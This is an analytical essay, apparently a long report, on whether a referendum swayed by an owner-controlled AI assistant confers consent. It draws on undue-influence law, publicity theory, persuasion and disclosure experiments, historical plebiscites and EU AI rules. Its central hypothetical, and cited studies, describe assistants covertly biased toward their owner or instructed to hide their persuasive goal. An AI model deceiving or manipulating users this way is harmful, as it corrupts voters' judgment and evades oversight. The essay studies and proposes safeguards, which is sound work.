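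Whether influence undermines consent also depends on who exerts it. Lord Nicholls said that a husband does nothing wrong by exaggerating the prospects of his business a little. But if his wife relies on him for major financial decisions, he owes her candour and fairness, and he abuses his influence if he puts his own interests first. Unlike a campaign leaflet, an AI assistant that people rely on for advice is in that husband's position. So true information can undermine consent when a trusted adviser secretly selects it to serve someone else. Providing a lot of it makes the problem worse, because it then looks like the whole story.

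McKenna worries mainly about the public as a whole. People depend on others to supply arguments on each side of an issue, in what McKenna calls a marketplace of arguments. Making arguments used to take time and effort, which limited how many anyone could contribute. A few companies can now produce them in enormous numbers, and ordinary people can't compete. The owners of these companies, even well-meaning ones, could then decide which arguments most people hear. Each voter might reason well about what she had heard, even though the electorate had heard mainly one side. The tests in consent law apply to one person at a time, so they would not detect this problem.

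### One patient and a whole electorate

When a wife proves undue influence, a court can give her back her home without cancelling other people's mortgages. It can't do the same with votes, because the ballot is secret and nobody can identify and remove the ballots of people who were misled. Annulling the result would also cancel the votes of people who chose freely.

British law lets a judge annul an election if corrupt or illegal practices were so widespread that they may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result. In 2015 a judge removed Lutfur Rahman, the mayor of the London borough of Tower Hamlets, on grounds including bribery, false statements about a rival and "undue spiritual influence". The judge found spiritual influence because 101 Muslim clerics and community leaders had signed a letter urging Muslims to vote for Rahman. Critics found this condescending. The other findings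 were easier to defend because they depended on what his campaign did and needed no theory about Muslim voters. Rahman could not stand in the rerun, but the borough elected him again in 2022, after his ban had ended.

A vote also binds the people who opposed it. A patient's consent doesn't let a surgeon operate on her neighbour, but the 60% who voted yes are authorizing the company's head to govern the other 40% too. Even if every yes voter met Faden and Beauchamp's conditions, that would explain only why he may rule those who voted yes. To explain why he may rule the rest, consent theorists still need what Locke described, an earlier agreement by everyone to accept majority decisions, and Simmons doubts most people ever made one. This problem affects every election, but it is more serious here because the losing side can't win the power back later.

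Finally, all these doctrines need a judge whom neither side controls. *Canterbury* held that courts, not doctors, set the standard for disclosure. But the company's head would control the army and the administration soon after the vote, so any court that ruled against him would depend on his officials to enforce its judgment. Delay would also help him. Miss Allcard lost her case because she waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood to ask for her money back. If a country took that long to discover the manipulation, there might be no court still able to hear the case, so a challenge would have to come before he took over.

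### Whether stricter rules would be enough

In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) doubt that it would be enough for legislators to respond with tougher rules on consent. They look at fields from online contracts and sex to plea bargaining and trade treaties, and find that courts and governments rely on consent more than they did fifty years ago, although fewer people trust it. Disclosure rules often give people too little information, too much or the wrong kind. Levinson and Pozen mainly object that such rules improve single transactions but leave the inequality of power behind them unchanged. A worker who learns more about a bad job offer, for example, may still have to take it.

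They would rather change the background conditions, for example by using competition law against dominant technology companies and by strengthening unions. They admit that this can restrict individual consent. Unions gain bargaining power partly by charging fees to workers who don't want to pay, a practice the US Supreme Court forbade for public employees in 2018.

Their pessimism about stricter rules seems less justified for a referendum than for online contracts. People click "I agree" so often that nobody could afford to advise them properly each time, whereas a country might vote on command of its army once in a century. Careful advice for every voter would be expensive, but the expense is small compared with the harm a mistake could do. But their point about background conditions is very strong here. An hour with an independent adviser has to counter ten years of daily conversation with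 an assistant, and it would do far more good if the voter had also been using a rival assistant all along. Competition law might have to stop people from all choosing the same product, even if it was the best one. That would be a real loss, though a small one compared with letting the product's owner become the main source of information about himself.

Levinson and Pozen also point to a danger in making votes easier to annul. Democracies depend on losers accepting defeat, and most Republican voters never accepted Donald Trump's defeat in 2020. If undue influence by AI became a ground for annulling elections, every losing side would allege it, often sincerely.

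The approach in *Waller-Edwards* could reduce this danger. Legislators could require protective steps whenever someone who controls a widely used assistant stands to gain from a vote, without anyone having to show that something improper had happened. Judges would mostly decide whether the company had taken those steps before polling day, which is much easier to determine than what influenced several million voters. As with the banks, a company that had taken the steps would usually keep its result, and a company that skipped them would know in advance that it risked losing it.

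## Whether openness about influence makes it legitimate

One of the easiest steps a legislature could require before a referendum is for the company to tell voters about its influence. A voter who knows that the assistant favours its owner can allow for that, as she would when reading his campaign leaflets. Philosophers have defended a broader idea, usually called publicity, that influence is acceptable only if the people exerting it could openly admit to it.

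### What a ruler could announce

Kant gave the idea its classic form in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if "their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the rule a person acts on. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small one because the small one divides its territory. If the large state announced the plan, other small states would unite against it, and Kant takes the need for secrecy as a sign that the plan is unjust. The company's head would fail the test if he acted on the rule that the assistant should favour him while voters thought it neutral, since announcing that rule would end their trust in its neutrality.

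The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) identifies two weaknesses in the test. One is that the result depends on how generally someone states the rule. Police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can announce that they sometimes carry out raids without warning. The company's head could likewise pass the test by announcing that businesses may use their products to promote their interests.

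The test's other weakness is that powerful actors can pass it more easily. Kant held that a ruler may openly threaten rebels with death, because announcing the threat does not undermine a ruler whose power is irresistible. By this reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more he can openly admit. An AI assistant so persuasive that warning people about its influence made no difference would pass the test, even if a less persuasive assistant failed it.

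The legal philosopher David Luban suggests that if publicity would defeat a plan, this should count against the plan only when the people who would defeat it have good reasons to do so. It would count against a plan to conquer small states, which have good reasons to resist, but not against a plan to arrest gangsters, who have no good reason to escape. An assistant that hides its bias from voters fails Luban's test because voters have a good reason to discount a biased adviser. But the test gives this result only if someone has first judged whose reasons are good.

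Kant claimed only that failing the publicity test shows an action to be wrong, not that passing shows it to be right. But he added that rules which need publicity to succeed agree with both justice and politics. Publishing audited hospital accounts is influence of this kind, since it persuades nobody unless people can look at the accounts.

### Doctrines for the few

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued almost the reverse in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that a lie might sometimes do more good than harm, but that if everyone knew this, people would lie far too often. An enlightened few might therefore follow a rule that they didn't teach to others, and should keep fairly quiet about doing so.

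Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected to a society in which an elite acts on reasons that the majority don't share and can't examine. He hoped for ethical institutions that would still work if people understood them, and the same hope underlies his critical theory principle.

Following Sidgwick's reasoning, the company's head could argue that citizens would be happier under his AI but would foolishly resist if they saw it steering them. Luban replies that leaders and wise people are both few, but this doesn't make the leaders wise. Citizens who didn't know about the steering could never check whether it was doing them any good.

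Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have defended Sidgwick's view that some acts are right only if done in secret. Brad Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others. Even if Sidgwick is right about an occasional kind lie, the referendum is different because the company's head claims that the people he deceived gave him the right to rule, while a doctor who tells a kind lie doesn't claim that the patient authorized it.

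John Rawls made publicity a condition of the original position, his imagined agreement in which people choose principles of justice. They choose knowing that everyone will know the principles and will know that everyone else does. He later asked for full publicity, under which citizens can also examine the whole justification for their institutions, so that social order doesn't depend on delusions about how those institutions work. One argument for this is that people can't freely identify with rules whose grounds they don't know. Another is that people support institutions they see as just, which makes those institutions stable. The second argument is weaker where AI shapes opinion, because a sufficiently persuasive assistant could make unjust institutions look just and so make them stable too.

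### Nudges and subliminal messages

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein discuss policies that steer people's choices without removing options, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. They borrow Rawls's publicity principle, under which a government should not choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. They reject subliminal messages even for good causes, because people can't monitor an influence they can't see, and they doubt that announcing such messages in advance would make them acceptable.

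The principle mainly restrains people with a sense of shame, because a ruler who is sure he is right will be willing to defend almost anything. Luc Bovens proposed a stricter standard in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), which distinguishes announcing a kind of influence from making each instance of it detectable. A watchful customer can notice that a canteen has put the salad at eye level, but a watchful viewer can't tell which programmes contain subliminal messages, even if the broadcaster announces that some do. Similarly, a notice that the assistant "may reflect the company's interests" wouldn't let voters tell which of its answers do.

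Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a different objection in 2010. Nudges that exploit flaws in people's thinking reduce their control over their own choices, and admitting to such a nudge needn't restore it. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether openness at least weakens the effect. Participants completed a hypothetical form about end-of-life care on which one type of treatment was already selected. The effect of the preselected option persisted even when participants were told about it and allowed to revise their answers. This suggests that nudges don't depend on deceit, but also that knowing about an influence may not be enough to let people resist it.

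### Power that nobody can inspect

Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* applies the requirement of publicity to power that people exercise through computers. According to a summary by his research group, the MINT Lab, Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. He argues that rulers owe an explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person a decision affects, because the community has to judge whether rulers are acting within their authority.

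Companies could end some of this opacity by publishing the instructions they give their systems. The rest is harder to remove, because even a model's developers can't fully explain why it gave a particular answer. A defender of AI might reply that nobody can observe a minister's thinking directly either. People judge ministers by their stated reasons and their records, and investigators can judge an assistant by repeated tests, which could show that it favours its owner even if they don't show how. Such tests seem enough for the referendum, but they are much less useful to a citizen who wants to know why an AI system stopped their benefits.

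### Telling people that an AI is speaking

A notice could tell voters that they are talking to an AI, who controls it and for what purpose, or how it chose its message for them. Experiments suggest that these disclosures have very different effects.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase with the AI label differed by about a tenth of a point from the increase with no label and by one point from the increase with the human label. Neither difference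 was statistically significant. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

Some earlier studies found a penalty for AI authorship, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). But several of them asked people to rate the message or its source, and people can rate a message poorly and still be persuaded by it.

A label also has little effect on people who already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Afterwards, 98–99% of each group said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one.

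### Telling people who controls it and why

Another group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label together with the bot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. These participants argued back more in their own minds, thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it.

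Everyone in the experiment, including the people who saw no label, had heard that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. Seeing the instructions therefore halved the effect in addition to whatever effect that knowledge had. The experiment can't show whether the position, the method or the order to conceal mattered most. It also tested only one conversation, and people might stop noticing the labels if they saw them every day.

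Vaguer warnings have done much worse:

- Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it. They remained about as sure that they were in the right, and no more willing to make amends.
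- In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, 2,582 people wrote about public questions while an AI suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their views moved towards the AI's. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.
- *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a shopping chatbot. Some shoppers saw a warning that it would promote certain products, which also carried "Sponsored" labels. After the researchers explained the persuasion to everyone, sales fell by 5 percentage points among these shoppers, virtually the same as among shoppers who had seen no warning.

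Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people believe a general warning but doubt that it applies to them. If that is right, the notice in the referendum should be specific. "This assistant has instructions to recommend a yes vote" would probably have more effect than "AI can be biased".

### Telling people why they got this message

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, matched political advertisements to people's personalities. In three studies with 1,767 participants, some of the matched advertisements came with a pop-up warning that the style seemed tailored to appeal to the reader. Participants rated matched advertisements as more persuasive than others, and the pop-up made no meaningful difference. The studies measured ratings rather than changes of opinion, so they are weaker evidence than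 the chatbot experiments. The pop-up also gave readers little to act on, since it didn't include the advertiser's name or what the advertiser had left out.

Explaining how an AI chose its words matters less in the referendum, because tailoring does little to make AI conversation more persuasive. It would matter more if the assistant told farmers that its owner would raise subsidies and told taxpayers that he would cut them. Each group would then need to see what the other had heard, and a notice about its own messages wouldn't show that.

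### When a warning changes nothing

If people's views shift just as much when they know who is influencing them, a defender of the company's head could say that they have knowingly accepted the influence. This is sometimes true. A voter who learns that the assistant is promoting a yes vote, checks its figures and finds them correct has no reason to change her mind.

But a vote can also stay the same because knowing about the influence never affected the belief behind it. Two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them. Ibrahim's participants trusted the chatbot less but kept the flattering opinion of themselves that it had encouraged, which isn't how people behave after reconsidering a belief in light of its source. So an unchanged vote after a warning doesn't by itself show that voters endorsed the influence.

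Experimenters could separate the two explanations by having the AI use sound arguments with some people and false ones with others. Disclosure would be helping people judge if it weakened only the false arguments, and making them more suspicious of everything if it weakened both equally. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise the related worry that governments which openly use chatbots to inform people may be penalized for being open about it.

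Disclosure can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for some of the bias but not enough, and ended up worse off than guessers who weren't told about it.

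Suppose the assistant added ten points to the yes vote in the referendum, and that publishing its instructions would have halved this effect. The company's head would then have won with 55% instead of 60%. That 55% would be better evidence of consent, because users would have had a fair chance to discount what the assistant told them, but the yes side would still have had no majority without the assistant's influence.

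### European law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act and its regulation on political advertising cover parts of this problem. Their main rules took effect at different times:

| Rule | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
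| Political advertising regulation (2024/900) | Requires advertisements to carry a label, name their sponsor and explain any targeting based on personal data | 10 October 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Requires chatbot makers to tell users they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and requires labels on deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Imposes record-keeping, risk management and human oversight on AI intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

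*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026. It left the main transparency duties unchanged, but gave makers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Companies that breach Article 50 of the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI Act Update*, from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

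Article 5 comes closest to a ban on manipulating voters, but it would be hard to use against the company's head. Regulators would have to show that the assistant seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and that this caused or was likely to cause significant harm. It is unclear whether electing the wrong person counts as such harm. The ban might not cover an assistant that told only favourable truths. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat transparency as one sign that persuasion is lawful, so a company could cite its own disclosures in its defence.

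Article 50 mainly requires the kind of notice that had no effect in the experiments. The advertising regulation requires a notice closer to the kind that worked, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it does not govern AI chatbots. The regulation's definition of political advertising includes messages that political actors produce in-house, so a court might extend it to an assistant whose owner is campaigning, though the company would surely contest this.

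The 2026 amendments strengthened enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most assistants whose maker also built the underlying model. It can order a company to keep records, order it to explain its system, and appoint independent auditors. These powers could secure the logs that critics of the referendum would need. But the Office can use them only to enforce the AI Act, which has no general rule that an assistant must reveal whom it has instructions to favour.

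### Necessary but not sufficient

Openness can't be enough to make influence legitimate, because Locke's robber openly shows the householder the knife and says what he wants. Likewise, in a country where people can get news only from his assistant, the company's head could announce that the assistant supports him. Citizens would know they were hearing one side but couldn't hear the other.

Whether openness is necessary is less obvious, since democracies keep many secrets, such as how each person voted and when police plan a raid. But citizens can know and debate the rules that permit this secrecy, and it doesn't corrupt the evidence they use to judge a candidate, as a hidden bias in the assistant does. Anyone who asks people for power while shaping what they hear about him must therefore tell them so, early enough for them to look for other sources, though he needn't explain how the assistant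 chose every sentence.

In principle, concealed influence could leave voters' consent intact, but only if it changed nobody's vote. Even then, whoever concealed it would have wronged the voters. Since that person controls the evidence, he should have to prove that the influence changed no votes. The law of undue influence similarly puts the burden of proof on the stronger party.

Publishing the assistant's instructions would not always be enough. The assistant may have learned to favour its owner without being instructed to, and he can't disclose a bias he doesn't know about. He would also have to let outsiders test the assistant before the vote and publish their findings.

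## What controlled referendums show about votes under a ruler's influence

Few rulers who put their own power to a vote have let outsiders examine how they won. Political scientists call such a vote a plebiscite, which *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* (Penadés and Velasco, 2023) defines as a popular vote whose question and date the executive controls. In the referendum case, the company's head chose both, though he held no office at the time. Rulers have also restricted rival campaigns, threatened opponents, made people vote in public and falsified the count.

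### Votes that rulers won

Napoleon Bonaparte took power in a coup in November 1799, and a new constitution made him First Consul. French men then voted on it. His brother Lucien, the interior minister, announced 3,011,007 votes in favour and 1,562 against. In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois showed that only about 1.55 million people had voted yes. Lucien's ministry had made up the rest, adding as many as 20,000 votes in a single locality.

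Napoleon would have won the 1800 vote easily without Lucien's fraud, which hid the fact that about three-quarters of the electorate had stayed away. In 1802, over 3.6 million people voted to make him consul for life, about 2.1 million more than had really voted yes in 1800. He had made peace with Britain and the Church by then, so much of the gain may have been sincere. But each voter had to record his choice beside his name in a register, so it is impossible to know how many voted yes out of gratitude and how many out of caution.

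Napoleon's nephew, Louis-Napoleon, won the French presidency in 1848 with about 74% of the vote in a contested election. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, so he staged a coup on 2 December 1851 and held a vote on it less than three weeks later. The official result was 92% in favour. The 1848 election is better evidence of his support, despite the lower percentage, because voters could choose another candidate.

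Adolf Hitler held four controlled referendums. The official yes vote was 95% for leaving the League of Nations in November 1933, 90% for adding the president's powers to his own in August 1934, 99% for sending troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, and 99% for annexing Austria in April 1938.

| Lever | France, 1800 | France, 1851 | Germany, 1933–1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether to accept the whole constitution | Whether to keep Louis-Napoleon in power and let him write a constitution | In 1938, one question covered both the annexation of Austria and Hitler's list for parliament |
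| Timing | The constitution was already in force | Within three weeks of the coup | Within about a month of each event |
| Rival campaigns | The government closed most political newspapers in Paris | Troops closed opposition newspapers | All other parties were illegal |
| Threats | Opponents had to sign their names | Martial law in many areas and mass arrests | Stormtroopers fetched people to the polls and attacked opponents |
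| Secrecy | None | Secret except for soldiers, but officials printed only yes ballots | Secret in law, but many voters did not trust it |
| Count | The ministry almost doubled the yes vote | Officials counted, and opponents such as Victor Hugo disputed the figures | In 1936 officials counted blank ballots as yes |

Hitler's early foreign policy was popular, and historians do not think his officials simply invented the majorities in his referendums. More than four million people voted no in 1934, so dissent was possible. But according to the official figures for November 1933, more than nine in ten prisoners in the Dachau concentration camp supported the government. Since even prisoners were recorded as supporting Hitler's government by such a large majority, the results can't show how many people outside the camp agreed with him.

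Hitler still feared a vote that somebody else controlled. On 9 March 1938 the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, announced a referendum on independence for 13 March, with a minimum voting age of 24 that would exclude many young Nazis. German troops crossed the border on 12 March. Hitler held his own vote on Austria in April, excluding Jews and many political opponents.

### Votes that rulers lost

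In November 1980, Uruguay's armed forces, which had ruled since 1973, put a new constitution to a vote. It would have given them a permanent role in government through a security council, and the only candidate for first president would have been one they approved. They had banned most established politicians from public life. They also chose the question and the date, and filled radio and television with advertisements for a yes vote.

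Uruguay's generals left some other means of influencing the vote unused. A few newspapers argued for a no vote, and two weeks before polling day a television channel broadcast a debate between two opponents of the draft constitution and two defenders. The ballot was secret and officials counted it honestly. Uruguayans had voted on constitutional changes several times before the dictatorship, under an electoral court they were used to trusting. About 57% voted no. The generals accepted the result and stayed in power for more than four more years, but they had to negotiate with the parties, and an elected president took office in 1985.

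Chile's Augusto Pinochet had already won two plebiscites. In 1978 he asked Chileans to support him against a vague foreign threat. In 1980 he asked them to accept a constitution, and officially won 67% in a vote with no electoral register and with blank ballots counted as yes. According to Swissinfo, that constitution required a yes-or-no vote eight years later on continuing the regime. If Pinochet won, he would have another eight years, and if he lost, there would be an open election the following year.

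The opposition at first demanded free elections instead but later decided to take part, and several safeguards made participation worthwhile. One was the voter register, which reopened in February 1987 under a new electoral service. Morales and Rubilar (2017), in *El efecto de las predisposiciones políticas y las condiciones sociales*, also credit a new electoral tribunal with raising the opposition's confidence. The register let watchers compare the number of ballots at each polling place with the number of people entitled to vote there. It also gave the opposition a reason to recruit voters. The economist Ethan Kaplan and colleagues found that the plebiscite led many less educated Chileans to register, and that people who had been old enough to vote in it were still more likely to vote three decades later.

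As another safeguard, each side got 15 minutes of national television every night for about a month. The Solutions Journal's *How Chile's Ad Men Ousted Pinochet* reports that the slot aired late and that Pinochet expected it to have little effect. His government still controlled everything else on television. According to a New Statesman report from the campaign, only two of about 17 national radio stations accepted the opposition's advertisements. The opposition used its television slots to promise happiness, freedom and fairness.

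Researchers disagree about how much these broadcasts mattered. *Can Television Bring Down a Dictator?* (González and Prem, 2018) estimates that exposure to television increased the opposition's vote, and that the effect was large compared with similar estimates from democracies. An earlier version (2017) also reports that companies linked to Pinochet lost stock market value after the broadcasts began. *Voting for Democracy* (Boas, 2015) compares otherwise similar voters in a survey taken after the vote, and finds that the opposition's advertisements made people more likely to vote no, while the government's had no discernible effect.

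Morales and Rubilar found that the no side was already ahead before the broadcasts, by 38% to 33% in November 1987 and by 41% to 31% in August 1988. A week before the vote it led by 53% to 20%. People who watched the broadcasts every day were more likely to favour no, though Pinochet's opponents had more reason to watch. The polls also greatly understated his support, and he won 43% of the vote against 54.7% for no. The broadcasts could have decided the result only if they moved about six voters in every hundred from yes to no. That is possible, but the opposition was leading before they aired, so it would probably have won an honest count without them.

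The opposition ran its own count, with watchers sending tallies from individual polling places to its computer centre, and a separate civic group estimated the result from a sample. On the night of 5 October, the government released early figures that showed "yes" ahead and then almost stopped publishing. The opposition's figures showed "no" winning. Soon after midnight General Fernando Matthei, head of the air force and a member of the ruling junta, told reporters outside the presidential palace that "no" had won. To declare a false result after that, Pinochet would have had to contradict both the published tallies and one of his own commanders.

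### Why rulers ask at all

Pinochet's defeat was unusual. Penadés and Velasco studied authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008 and found that over 41% held at least one referendum, and that rulers almost never lost them. Regimes that held a referendum lasted about 46% longer than those that didn't, after allowing for wealth, elections and the type of regime. The risk of a coup fell for roughly ten years afterwards. Large protests also became less likely for a few years, but this result was clear in only one of their three models.

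Some of this may be because rulers who were already secure were more willing to hold a vote. But Penadés and Velasco's earlier work found that plebiscites tend to come early in a regime's life and when the ruler's position is less stable.

Their explanation doesn't require anyone to believe the result. When a ruler wins a huge majority, potential plotters learn that he can make the whole state work for him. Opponents learn that almost any neighbour might be a supporter, or at least willing to pass as one, so it becomes risky to say what they think. Hume's usurper was safe from his officers for the same reason. In 1978 the Chilean underground tried to counter this with the message "Do not say YES when you mean NO". Such a plebiscite can protect a ruler without changing what anyone wants, so it is no evidence of consent.

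Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe (2018) found in *Explaining the Paradox of Plebiscites* that votes with more than 99% in favour were most common in ethnically divided dictatorships and in regimes built around one man's rule, which needed a way to make people declare their loyalty. Totalitarian states had other ways of doing this.

Some rulers hold referendums mainly to get permission for something that earlier rules forbid. General Mamady Doumbouya took power in Guinea in a 2021 coup, and a charter then barred him from standing in the elections that were to follow. On 21 September 2025 Guineans voted on a constitution without that bar. The authorities had suspended the main opposition parties a month earlier, and the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged them to lift their bans on parties and media before the vote. The official result was 89% in favour, on a turnout of 86%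 that the opposition disputed. Doumbouya won the presidency in December.

Leaders who leave their opponents free to campaign risk losing a referendum. In November 2025 President Daniel Noboa of Ecuador asked voters to allow foreign military bases and to elect an assembly that would write a new constitution. About 60% rejected each proposal. *The Rise of Referendums* (Qvortrup, 2017) had found that votes called by populist leaders generally went against them, and that plebiscites in dictatorships had become less common.

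### Which levers AI makes unnecessary

The company's head offers the vote as proof that he has a right to rule, so he needs a believable majority. Threats and fraud would undermine that proof, and he needs neither if his assistant has persuaded enough people before polling day. He can let people vote in secret and let his critics count the ballots. He can also let his opponents campaign, provided that enough voters ask the assistant what to make of their arguments. Guriev and Treisman's informational autocrats, by contrast, usually had to silence their critics. A 60% result also looks like an ordinary election, whereas historians had reason to distrust a 99.9% result as soon as they saw it.

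AI makes control over a referendum's question and date more useful to a ruler. A company could test hundreds of wordings on simulated voters and learn from conversations with real ones when support was highest. It could also campaign hardest in the last few days, before the effect of its conversations faded. Chile's constitution had fixed the year of Pinochet's plebiscite long before, which limited his choice of date.

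Pinochet and Uruguay's generals both misjudged their chances of winning. People who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear, and this has sometimes led rulers to hold votes they then lost. A ruler whose AI assistant talked to half the country would be less likely to misjudge his support. He could wait to hold a vote until he was ahead, or not hold one at all.

Most of the safeguards that worked in Chile would not stop persuasion of this kind. A secret ballot protects people from punishment for their choice, but a persuaded voter isn't voting out of fear. A register stops people from voting twice, but a persuaded voter votes only once. Observers at the polling place would see nothing wrong, and the opposition's parallel count would confirm that the company's head had won.

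Equal airtime would help more because it changes what voters hear before they decide. Pinochet's propaganda was public, so the opposition could watch it and reply the next night. But the assistant could answer each opposition broadcast in private conversations with voters, and the opposition would not know which claims to rebut.

Defenders of the company's head can fairly point out that the rulers of Uruguay and Chile lost referendums despite dominating broadcasting, which suggests that voters are hard to manipulate. But Chileans could compare the broadcasts with fifteen years of Pinochet's rule, including a severe economic crisis in 1982, and many knew someone his police had imprisoned. Citizens who have never lived under the rule of the company's head have no such record to check. How his company has treated them as customers is some evidence of his competence, but little evidence of how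 he would use an army.

Independent polls could reveal more than the safeguards on polling day. Chile's pollsters began almost a year before the plebiscite, so historians can see that the opposition was ahead before its broadcasts started. Similar polls before the company head's referendum might show support jumping from 45% to 60% in the last three weeks. That would be a good reason to examine what the assistant had been telling people, though it would not prove that the assistant caused the jump. If support had instead grown slowly over ten years of daily use of the assistant, a year of polling before the vote would show hardly any change.

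## Voting and ratification procedures that resist AI manipulation

Legislatures could write rules in advance for any vote that would give power to someone who controls a widely used AI assistant, because a sudden jump in support may not show up in polls until days before the vote. Some rules would limit the assistant's influence on voters, while others would be meant to keep any influence it does have from deciding the result or making that result permanent.

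### Separating the asker from the informers

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published a *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* in 2007. The code isn't binding, but it is the closest thing Europe has to a common standard. Under the code, a referendum question must be clear, must not suggest an answer, and must not combine unrelated parts. Public authorities must give voters both sides' arguments and must not spend public money campaigning for either side.

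Hitler's 1938 ballot would have failed this standard because it combined the annexation of Austria with his list for parliament. The vote on the company's head might also fail, because voters could not let him run the national AI system without also giving him the army. The neutrality rule binds public authorities, so it would not have covered him before the vote, when he held no office. The commission revised the code in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released.

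In 1995 Ireland's Supreme Court held that the government may not spend public money promoting one side of a referendum. In November 2012, two days before a vote on children's rights, the court found that the government's own booklet and website had broken this rule. The vote went ahead, 58% voted yes, and a later challenge failed because the challenger couldn't show that the material had affected the outcome. A legislature could extend the Irish rule to companies by requiring their AI assistants to decline to discuss any referendum in which the company stands to gain. Anyone could check whether an assistant complied. But the assistant could still influence the vote without mentioning the referendum, for example by praising its owner's hospitals or dwelling on the government's failures.

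Regulators could instead let the assistant answer and test what it tells people, but this is difficult. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes an audit just before the American midterms. In five states, 160 ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. According to the paper's full title, the answer "depends on who's asking", so an inspector who opens a fresh account may never see what the assistant tells a long-time user. The researchers had two AI models rate the answers for partisan slant, one made by Anthropic and the other by OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT. Using a second company's model was a sensible check on the first, but it works only if the two companies don't want the same result.

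*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined background notes written by Grok and traced their pro-life slant mainly to a single guideline. Without that guideline, the slant was no longer statistically significant. Inspectors could find such a guideline if the company gave them its instructions and they could switch them off one at a time.

### Rival and independent advisers

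Costello's experiments, in which a chatbot corrected conspiracy theories, suggest that a second assistant can undo what the first one did. But voters have to consult it, and the company that owns the first assistant can give them reasons not to. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Attacking the chatbot's neutrality beforehand cut its persuasive effect by 28%. The company's head could do this to a rival assistant with a speech calling it a tool of his opponents, but a good rival would keep most of its effect.

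*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning, given to some people before they talked with an AI that was trying to change their minds. One of its studies also told some of them about the AI's motives. As the title reports, the intervention helped protect people, a more hopeful result than in earlier experiments, where general warnings did nothing. The wording and timing of a warning probably matter a good deal.

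An electoral authority could require every assistant to answer questions about the referendum with two replies side by side, one from each campaign's chosen adviser, so that voters wouldn't have to seek out the opposing view. It could also limit the length of the replies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters when it had to write at about their length and speed. A limit would leave voters some time to think about each claim, although they could keep asking for more.

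Voters could get independent advice from someone neither campaign chose, much as English banks must make sure a wife receives such advice before she puts up her home for her husband's debts. The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, proposes publicly funded AI tools that check claims and summarize ballot measures in plain language, but he warns that short summaries can leave people feeling informed when they haven't grasped the trade-offs. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* gives a general-purpose model careful written instructions instead of building a new one, which a small civic group could afford. But if the model belongs to the company whose head is seeking power, the advice may reflect biases from the model's training.

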